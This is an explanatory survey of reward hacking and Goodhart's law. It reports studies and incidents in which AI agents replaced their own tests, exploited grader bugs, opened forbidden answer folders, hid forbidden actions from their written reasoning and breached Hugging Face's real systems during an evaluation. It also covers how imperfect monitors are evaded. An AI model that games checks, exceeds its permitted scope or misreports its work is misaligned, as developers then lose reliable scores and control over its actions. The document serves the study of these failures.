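The proposed alternative, FALCON, runs attacks against the code. Before training, a language model reads solutions written by the untrained model and prepares a fixed set of attacks for each task. During training, code loses its security reward only if one of these attacks causes a violation the system can observe.

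A successful attack is better evidence of a vulnerability than a warning from a static analyser, which may flag harmless code. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, because the attacks target weaknesses in the untrained model's solutions, and training may produce code with different weaknesses. Preparing new attacks at every training step would reduce the risk of missing these, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

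## AI agents that break rules to raise a score

Code can pass its tests without cheating and still be insecure. An AI agent, which can run commands, edit files and use websites over many steps, may also be able to pass by rewriting the tests, finding the answer online or breaking into the computer that holds it. In these cases, the benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

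METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting the task setup. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so a failure to understand what users want doesn't explain the behaviour.

### Grading only the result

Developers train agents on many tasks that a program can grade. The program may run tests, compare the agent's answer with a stored one, or check whether the agent has found a hidden piece of text. The program usually receives only the final result.

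Suppose the rules of a task forbid the agent to open a folder containing the answer. Attempts that follow the rules succeed one time in ten, and attempts that open the folder succeed nine times in ten. If a correct answer earns 1 point, following the rules earns 0.1 points on average and opening the folder earns 0.9, so training favours opening the folder. On an easy task, both earn about 1 point, so training doesn't favour following the rules. On a task that is impossible without the folder, only opening it earns anything.

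The US standards agency NIST advises developers to design training tasks carefully, so that models do not learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This is difficult because the designer has to think of these solutions before the model finds them.

### A small model that learned to replace its tests

*Steering RL Training* tested whether a model would learn such a route without encouragement. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. The grader checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests(). A solution could define its own run_tests() to replace the real one, and it earned full marks if the replacement checked nothing. The prompt named the function but did not mention that it could be replaced.

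Before training, the model replaced the tests, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of its answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, generated 16 answers to each problem and made those that scored above their group's average more likely. Each training step used 256 answers, so one that replaced the tests would at first appear in about one step in five. But if the other 15 answers to that problem were wrong, it would be the only one with full marks. Within about 80 to 100 steps, such exploits outnumbered correct solutions in every run.

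In 79 per cent of cases in the final evaluation, the trained models gave a wrong solution and replaced the test with one it passed. In another 14 per cent, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test. The grader gave those answers the same reward as an ordinary correct solution, so training did not discourage replacing the test.

The researchers also trained the model on the same problems with the loophole closed, and its rate stayed at about zero. This comparison is much better evidence of the cause than comparisons of finished commercial models. The evaluation also varied the function's name, so the models had not simply memorised "run_tests".

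Confusion about the function's purpose may account for some of the 79 per cent. When the prompt explained that the function raises an error if a test fails, the rate after training was about 21 per cent. The researchers ran that variation only once, and results varied a lot between runs, so the difference is uncertain.

### Penalising the exploit during training

The obvious fix is to add a monitor that looks for exploits and to penalize each one it finds. *Steering RL Training* set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. With a perfect monitor, the exploit rate stayed at about zero, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

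Few real tasks have a perfect monitor. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of exploits, the average exploit still earns

1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1

A wrong solution gets no reward for correctness, so the exploit remains worthwhile on problems the model can rarely solve. The researchers simulated a 90 per cent accurate monitor by flipping some of the perfect monitor's labels. The model learned the exploit in one of three training runs, and the average exploit rate was 15 per cent.

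A larger penalty would make the average negative, but it would also make false alarms do more harm. Another language model, used as a judge, caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of exploits during training but was right only about half the time overall. Penalising the models based on its judgements gave some protection but made them noticeably worse at programming, probably because they lost points for honest solutions.

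The best imperfect monitor was a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. It was 80 per cent accurate during training, but the runs that used it as a penalty had an exploit rate of zero. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect an early stage of the behaviour. Accuracy also combines missed exploits with false alarms, which affect training differently, so it predicts poorly which monitor will work.

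The models may also have learned to evade some of the monitors. In the runs where exploits took hold despite a monitor, its accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one run, answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to establish that evasion caused the fall.

### Why another team struggled to produce the behaviour

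Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, expected reinforcement learning to produce exploits easily. Their *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, some trivial and some difficult. The problem descriptions contained hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

The team trained Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, both larger than the model in *Steering RL Training*. They tried many variations, but the models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

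To find out why, the team fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and then tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry a tendency to exploit loopholes from one problem to another. This would also explain why *Steering RL Training* succeeded with the same model family. In that paper's setup, one trick worked on every problem and the prompt named the function to replace, so each success made the model more likely to use the trick on the next problem. In EleutherAI's tests, a model that had found one loophole often faced a different one on the next problem. No experiment has yet compared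 the two setups on the same model.

### Observed and hidden reward

In the coding experiments, the researchers had to work out afterwards which answers had cheated. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) instead calculated both an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward, which measures the true objective, in every run. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small maps on which an agent moves one cell at a time.

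In the Absent Supervisor task, a shortcut crosses a forbidden cell. The observed reward deducts points for taking it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always deducts them. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it can also collect observed reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow.

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Before training, all four scored near the bottom of the scale and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward. The table gives approximate scores after training for the two largest models. Both 14B runs stopped before training had fully settled.

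| Task and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |

Training produced the gap between observed and hidden reward, but it did not necessarily lower the hidden reward. In Absent Supervisor, these larger models' hidden reward rose as they learned to reach the goal, but their observed reward rose more. Someone who looked only at the observed reward would be right that the models had improved but would overestimate by how much.

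Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding route at once, and training reinforced it before they tried anything else. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Neither a longer record of past moves nor an algorithm that assigned credit to individual steps helped.

Poor exploration can explain why the agents kept using the short cut when a supervisor was present and it lost them points. But when no supervisor is present, the short cut earns more observed reward than the safe route, so agents that explored better would still take it. Boat Race has a similar problem, because the observed reward gave almost no training signal in favor of completing laps. A larger model without this training completed laps properly and earned a hidden reward of 48, but its observed reward was about 24, hardly more than the 22 from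 stepping back and forth.

The prompts described neither the goal nor the rules, so these agents had not disobeyed an instruction. In a separate test without training, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Stating the goal raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, which closed a little over half the gap to the model that scored 48.

An agent can also earn a good hidden score by accident. In a task that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect.

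### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was scoring models on a hacking challenge before release when its agents attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The challenge allowed hacking within the test, but the agents had no permission to enter another company's systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the attack as an attempt to obtain a benchmark solution, but its summary is only one sentence long and is weak evidence of motive.

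### How often current models cheat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it breaks the task's rules or falls outside its scope, and the model uses it to reach the goal by an unintended route. The model need not intend to deceive, and the figures include failed attempts.

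All five models cheated in some runs without being prompted to. In AISI's chart, as reported by The Decoder, the rates range from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Chance alone could move GPT-5.4's rate by about three points either way, so it may not really cheat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate was 12.6 per cent.

AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating and warns that this search may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training matter as well as capability.

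In one case, a task was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Asking the models afterwards did not reliably detect cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes called it permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent.

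Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures cheating on more ordinary work. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

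The table combines rates from the tracker with others that the news site Fakti.bg reported from it in December 2026.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The average can hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate may also be partly due to its greater tendency to recognise tests.

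Another benchmark gives much higher rates for some developers' models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that measures how often models take shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 per cent, and Grok had the highest, at 78 per cent. The second-lowest rate was 39 per cent, so any OpenAI model in the comparison must have cheated in at least that share of cases, although GPT-6.2 Astra came out later.

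The models and tasks in Gray Swan's table differ from those in AISI's study, so the table's lower rates are not evidence that cheating has declined since then. AISI's tests require hacking, so a forbidden target is often close to a permitted one. None of these rates is an estimate of how often agents cheat in everyday use. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in its tests had exceeded their scope on the real internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

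### Does learning to cheat spread?

A model might learn only one exploit, or it might become more willing to break rules in general. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* found that the behaviour spread to some extent. Models fine-tuned on fairly harmless exploits then used exploits that required serious harm and evading oversight. The researchers caution that the models may have recognised the tests.

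In 2025, Anthropic trained a model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes and tracked it on six separate tests of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. The model did worse on all six from about the time it began to exploit the loopholes in more than 2 per cent of episodes. In a comparison run, Anthropic penalised the exploits, and the misalignment scores did not rise.

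*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced this result in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Closing the loopholes reduced the misalignment, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the exploit or presents it as acceptable. Developers remove that prompt before they use the model. One explanation is that the model is not disobeying when it uses an exploit the prompt allows, so rewarding the exploit does not teach it to disobey.

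*Steering RL Training* found inoculation prompting less effective, with only modest and inconsistent protection against the exploit itself. The two results are compatible, because a model can keep using an exploit in coding tasks without behaving worse elsewhere.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to inoculate a model by training it on invented documents designed to give it a particular belief. Behavioural tests suggested the model had adopted the belief, but learning the exploits still made it more misaligned. The document training had also increased misalignment before any exploits appeared, mainly on a test of whether the model would disrupt monitoring.

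How far cheating spreads depends on the training prompt and the model as well as the exploit. Inoculation prompting altered the spread by changing the training prompt. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning tests, GPT-OSS extended the behaviour to new exploits much more readily than Qwen did after similar training. But EleutherAI measured only exploits in coding problems, so Qwen's low rate there is not evidence against the wider misalignment that Anthropic found.

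## How optimisation erodes a property the reward omits

The drone that overheated its motors and the language model that replaced its tests both scored well, but they need different fixes. Training for smooth commands largely fixed the drone. Increasing the language model's reward for correct code would not stop it from replacing its tests as long as a replaced test still earned full marks.

In the cases so far, a search for reward erodes a property in four main ways. The property and the reward may both require the same resource, such as effort, time or money, so that giving up some of the property earns more reward. The property may not affect the reward, so that the search can lose it by chance. The reward may contain an error that some behaviour exploits. And when a developer picks the top scorer from many candidates, the winner's score is probably inflated by luck.

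| Case | Main mechanism | What else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| LQG controllers | Competition: tighter control uses up stability margin | Indifference: aircraft controllers with similar costs had very different margins |
| Robot motors | Competition: extreme commands earn slightly more | Drift: some policies oscillated even where smooth commands were best |
| ACAS X | Competition: fewer alerts leave less time to stop a fast climb | Error: the table sometimes mistimed an encounter |
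| Traffic | Error: average speed hardly counts a stopped car | |
| Epidemic and insulin | Competition: lower health risk costs goodwill or money | |
| GPT-4o | Error: people sometimes approve of flattery (probable cause) | Competition: honesty can cost approval |
| Code security | Indifference: secure and insecure code pass the same tests | Competition: security takes extra work |
| CUDA kernels | Error: a kernel could pass with an old answer | Selection: the search kept the fastest of many kernels |
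| AI agents | Error: the grader accepted a replaced test | Indifference: some models solved the problem and still replaced the test |

Kernels that exploit an error in the test may be rare, but the CUDA search tries many kernels, so it is likely to find one that does and keep it for its speed. Running the test again helps separate luck from an exploit. A kernel that looked fast because of a random timing error will usually be slower the second time, while one that reads an old answer from memory can be just as fast.

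Something similar happened in ACAS X without random sampling. When the model's timing of an encounter was wrong, ACAS X could select an advisory because the model underestimated that advisory's danger.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional form, the proxy differs from the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and goal were correlated. In the causal form, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy may not advance the goal. In the adversarial form, someone else games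 the proxy.

Lucky errors are the regressional form. The car that stopped on the ramp is the extremal form, because ordinary drivers almost never stop there. Approval ratings are closer to the causal form. A good answer causes approval, but flattery can raise approval without improving the answer.

The measured and unmeasured parts of a task also compete causally, even when performance on the two is correlated across agents. The correlation arises because an agent that works longer does better at both. But if an agent moves effort from the unmeasured part to the measured part, its measured performance improves and its unmeasured performance gets worse.

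Indifference doesn't fit the list well, because the property can disappear while the proxy stays the same. Every case in the table can be explained without an adversary, although an agent that studies its own scorer comes close to being one.

The forms also differ in how easily a designer can allow for them. *Embedded Agency* considers the regressional form the easiest to beat, because a designer can use statistics to correct for a noisy measure. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

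### Competition for limited effort

Economists studied this problem in human workers first. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results may spend less time on class discussion.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI systems. In their model, the designer cares about several qualities, but the evaluation measures only some of them. All the qualities share a fixed amount of effort, and each additional unit of effort spent on a quality improves it by less than the one before.

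A number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the score drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to what the designer wants. If w is a quality's true importance and r is its weight in the score, the system behaves as if the weights were

measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Suppose there is one unit of effort and two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort it receives. The best plan splits the effort evenly. Each quality is then √0.5, or 0.71, and the total value is 1.41. If λ is 0.8 and both r and w are 1, the effective weights are 1 and 0.2. The system now puts 25 times as much effort into the measured quality as into the other. The measured quality rises to 0.98, the other falls to 0.20, and the total value falls to 1.18.

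| λ | Effective weight of unmeasured quality | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When effort is split in the best way between the measured and unmeasured qualities, moving a little of it to the measured one does almost no harm, because the last bit of effort adds the same value to either. As the unmeasured quality gets less effort, each further reduction does more damage. A developer who tries a little optimisation and finds no harm therefore has weak evidence about what a lot of it would do.

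Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than it would under the best plan. They also prove that the designer ends up worse off if the best plan gives that quality some effort, since otherwise ignoring it does no harm.

In this example, total value cannot fall below 1, because the neglected quality cannot fall below zero. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that the loss can be far worse when the proxy depends on only some of the features that matter. Skalse and colleagues describe the result as showing that the true reward can become arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each further gain in a feature is worth less and requires giving up more of the others. Optimising only the features in the proxy therefore leads to larger losses in the omitted features for smaller gains.

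### Do more tools make it worse?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that writes five checks per tool would cover at most 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100.

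These percentages weight every interaction equally, though many may hardly matter. Wang and Huang suggest a direct test, giving one model more tools and measuring whether qualities the evaluation leaves out get worse, but they report no such experiment.

One score can in principle rank every outcome correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The difficulty is building a score that depends on every important quality in the right way. Wang and Huang go further in answering the objection that a single test of the final result could cover all the interactions at once. They argue that one number can guide the agent in only one direction and leaves every other direction uncontrolled. This is too strong, because in their own model the designer's total value is a single number, and a system that maximised it would be perfect.

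### When qualities support each other

The theorem also assumes that effort spent on one quality does nothing for the others. Suppose instead that a share s of the effort spent on the measured quality also benefits the unmeasured one. With effective weights of 1 and 0.2 as before, the totals become:

| Share s | Best possible total | Total when the score drives effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.18 |
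| 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion, but write that it persists as long as the link is imperfect. In this example, however, a share of one half removes the distortion completely, because the best plan then also puts all effort into the measured quality. The LQR controller is a real example of such a link. Its reward omits stability margins, but the optimal controller has good ones anyway.

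The result also fails if effort is not scarce. Suppose each quality stops improving after half a unit of effort, so that the two no longer compete for it. A system that has earned all the available reward still has half a unit left, and if it gives even a small weight to the unmeasured quality, it will put the spare effort there. If it gives that quality no weight, nothing determines where the spare effort goes, because the reward is the same either way.

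Evidence from the coding agents weakly supports the idea that security and working code compete for an agent's attention. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent to identify likely security weaknesses itself, the number of secure solutions rose slightly and the number of working ones fell. The agent may have focused on security at the expense of making the code work, but with only one comparison, the result could be due to chance.

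### Tied scores

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses cases where several actions are equally good according to the reward. In these cases, a small change in the reward can abruptly switch the best policy, even though the best achievable score hardly changes.

For example, the safe and unsafe versions of the function that opens a user's file both pass all eleven tests, so they earn the same reward. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.001 for shorter code, the unsafe version, which is shorter, becomes the only best answer. If one action is clearly best in every situation, a small enough change to the reward does not change which action is best.

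The same sensitivity can make the problem easy to fix. A bonus of 0.001 for checking the folder would make the safe version the only optimal one, if the developer can detect the check. The correction must be much larger when the unmeasured quality competes with what the reward measures. In the effort example, raising the unmeasured quality's weight from 0 to 0.2 raises the quality itself only to 0.20.

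Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for some randomness, removes the jumps. But if the weight on randomness is 0.1 and the file function has only these two versions, the best policy under the bonus for shorter code still writes the unsafe version about 50.2 per cent of the time.

When policies earn exactly the same reward, the result of training depends on the policy's initial behaviour and on chance in the search. This is a serious weakness for code, because models start by imitating human programmers, who make security mistakes. Near-ties have a similar effect. For example, Venkataraman and Seiler's aircraft controllers had similar control costs but quite different stability margins.

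### Can a proxy be safe for every policy?

A designer might try to fix a reward that contains an exploitable error by replacing it with one that doesn't. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and unhackable if no such change exists. A designer could safely optimise either of two unhackable rewards in place of the other.

An unhackable pair of rewards is of little use if the rewards are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or if one is trivial (it gives every policy the same score). Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist, and the answer depends on which policies are possible.

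In the cleaning robot example, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. This changes if the robot can clean a room with some probability. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both rewards. One that cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse robot the higher score.

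| Set of policies | What Skalse and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| All policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state | Unhackable pairs are always equivalent or include a trivial reward |
| Only policies within a fixed distance of the best score | The same |
| Only policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state | The same |
| Any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, such as all policies without randomness | Every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it |
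| Other infinite sets | Some allow such pairs and some do not |

Each of the first three sets contains a region in which a policy can change slightly in every direction. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so two rewards that rank policies differently must also differ on some small change. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than the theorem because it omits equivalent rewards and states that one of the two rewards must be constant.

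The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists for a finite set, but the proxy a designer chooses may not be suitable. The results also assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. Two rewards count as hackable even if they conflict only over a policy that no search would find. The paper's example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy can therefore be harmless in practice, depending on which policies the search reaches and in what order.

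### Why true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the order with geometry. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and the total reward rises steadily as the policy moves in that direction.

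A search that starts inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the policy reaches a face, because it cannot take an action more than 100% of the time. To gain more proxy reward, it then has to move along the face, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe a policy. The proxy is x, and the true reward might be either 0.6x + 0.8y or 0.6x − 0.8y. Both are at a 53-degree angle to the proxy. The search increases x until it reaches a boundary of the feasible region. Each further unit of movement along that boundary adds 0.6 to x and subtracts 0.8 from y.

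| | Proxy gain per unit moved | True gain if the reward is 0.6x + 0.8y | True gain if the reward is 0.6x − 0.8y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the face | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Along the face | 0.6 | −0.28 | 1.0 |

A designer who knows only the angle cannot tell which column applies. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop the search as soon as some possible true reward would fall. If θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible, the rule is to stop when

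proxy gain per unit moved < sin θ × steepest possible proxy gain

Here sin θ is 0.8 and the steepest gain is 1, so the search stops at the face, where the gain drops to 0.6. Stopping there avoids the loss in the first case but gives up the large gain in the second. More optimisation makes a decline more likely because the proxy gain per unit moved never rises along the path of steepest ascent.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They drew a true reward and another reward at random, then trained policies on mixtures of the two. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often a careful designer's reward would fail.

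The stopping rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world and its size. A designer who underestimates the angle may lose the protection entirely. Expert judgements of the true reward could help to estimate the angle, but they cost money.

### Selecting lucky errors

The geometry assumes a fixed error in the reward. Luck can also mislead a search when the error is random. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality X plus an unrelated error Z with an average of zero. If both follow a normal distribution, a candidate that scores above average by some amount is, on average, truly better by

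that amount × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. A developer who picks the top scorer should therefore expect to be disappointed.

Although quality may fall short of what the score suggests, a higher score in this formula always means higher expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses this point to show that luck of this kind can't fully explain why true quality starts to fall.

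Rare, very large scoring errors have a different effect. Suppose one answer in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score. The highest-scoring of ten answers will almost never be one of these, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 almost certainly will, because about ten of them trigger the bug and the highest-scoring of those ten is selected. If the bug is unrelated to quality, drawing 10,000 answers therefore gives about the same result as drawing ten. If the answers that trigger it are much worse than the rest, selection can do worse than picking at random.

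In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) draw a similar distinction between weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, and strong Goodhart's law, where it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error's distribution (how common very large errors are). Earlier work cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also compares the tails of the goal and the error.

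A measure can be accurate on ordinary candidates and still fail under heavy selection. A developer who checks a hundred typical answers will probably see none of the errors that determine which of 10,000 answers scores highest.

### Curves from 2022

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measured this effect in language models related to GPT-3. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and used the large one to measure true quality.

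True quality first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: true quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast errors reduce it. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with the number of samples. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

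| Answers sampled (n) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, 1,000 samples is close to the best number, and 60,000 gives a slightly worse answer. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000.

For the same divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less over-optimisation than best-of-n. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the pressure different methods apply. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve true quality at a given divergence, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their training settings.

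A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. It gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true quality. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, however, larger networks learned harmful strategies that smaller ones did not. The language comparison covered only two model sizes, so it is weak evidence that greater capability is safe.

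### What later work added

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation persisted when training corrected for answer length, so length was not the whole problem. The study used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

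The 2022 experiments showed that more preference data helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the KL divergence the designer allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Raising the allowed divergence, K, helps at first. Once K exceeds log M, where M is the amount of data, the data contain too little information to support further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The designer should therefore raise K no faster than log M.

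The formula implies that data have sharply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 35 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

Their theorem limits how much a policy can gain, whatever method turns the data into a policy, but it does not by itself predict that quality will fall after that limit. Their judge was a model, as in the 2022 experiments, so neither set directly measures what people would prefer.

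### Errors that do no harm

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always reduce true quality. If a reward is too high by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it also optimises true quality. Wahi credits Khalaf and colleagues (2025) with identifying four ways true quality can change as selection methods such as best-of-n apply more optimisation: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

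A property the reward omits can also stay unchanged while the score rises. Wahi describes a prompt change that made a system copy the vocabulary its automated judge favoured. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Some errors even help learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their model, training favours an answer at a rate equal to

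its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 per cent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. Training then reinforces the mediocre answer about 89 times as strongly as the best one, mainly because the policy gives it 100 times as often. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time.

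If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low reward, the policy moves straight towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

They also trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward worked well. This is not a general rule, because in some other tests with one much easier constraint, the half rewards worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Still, the result suggests caution about rewarding code by the share of tests it passes.

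These helpful errors affect how fast a policy learns something the designer can already define. They don't justify leaving security or stability out of a reward.

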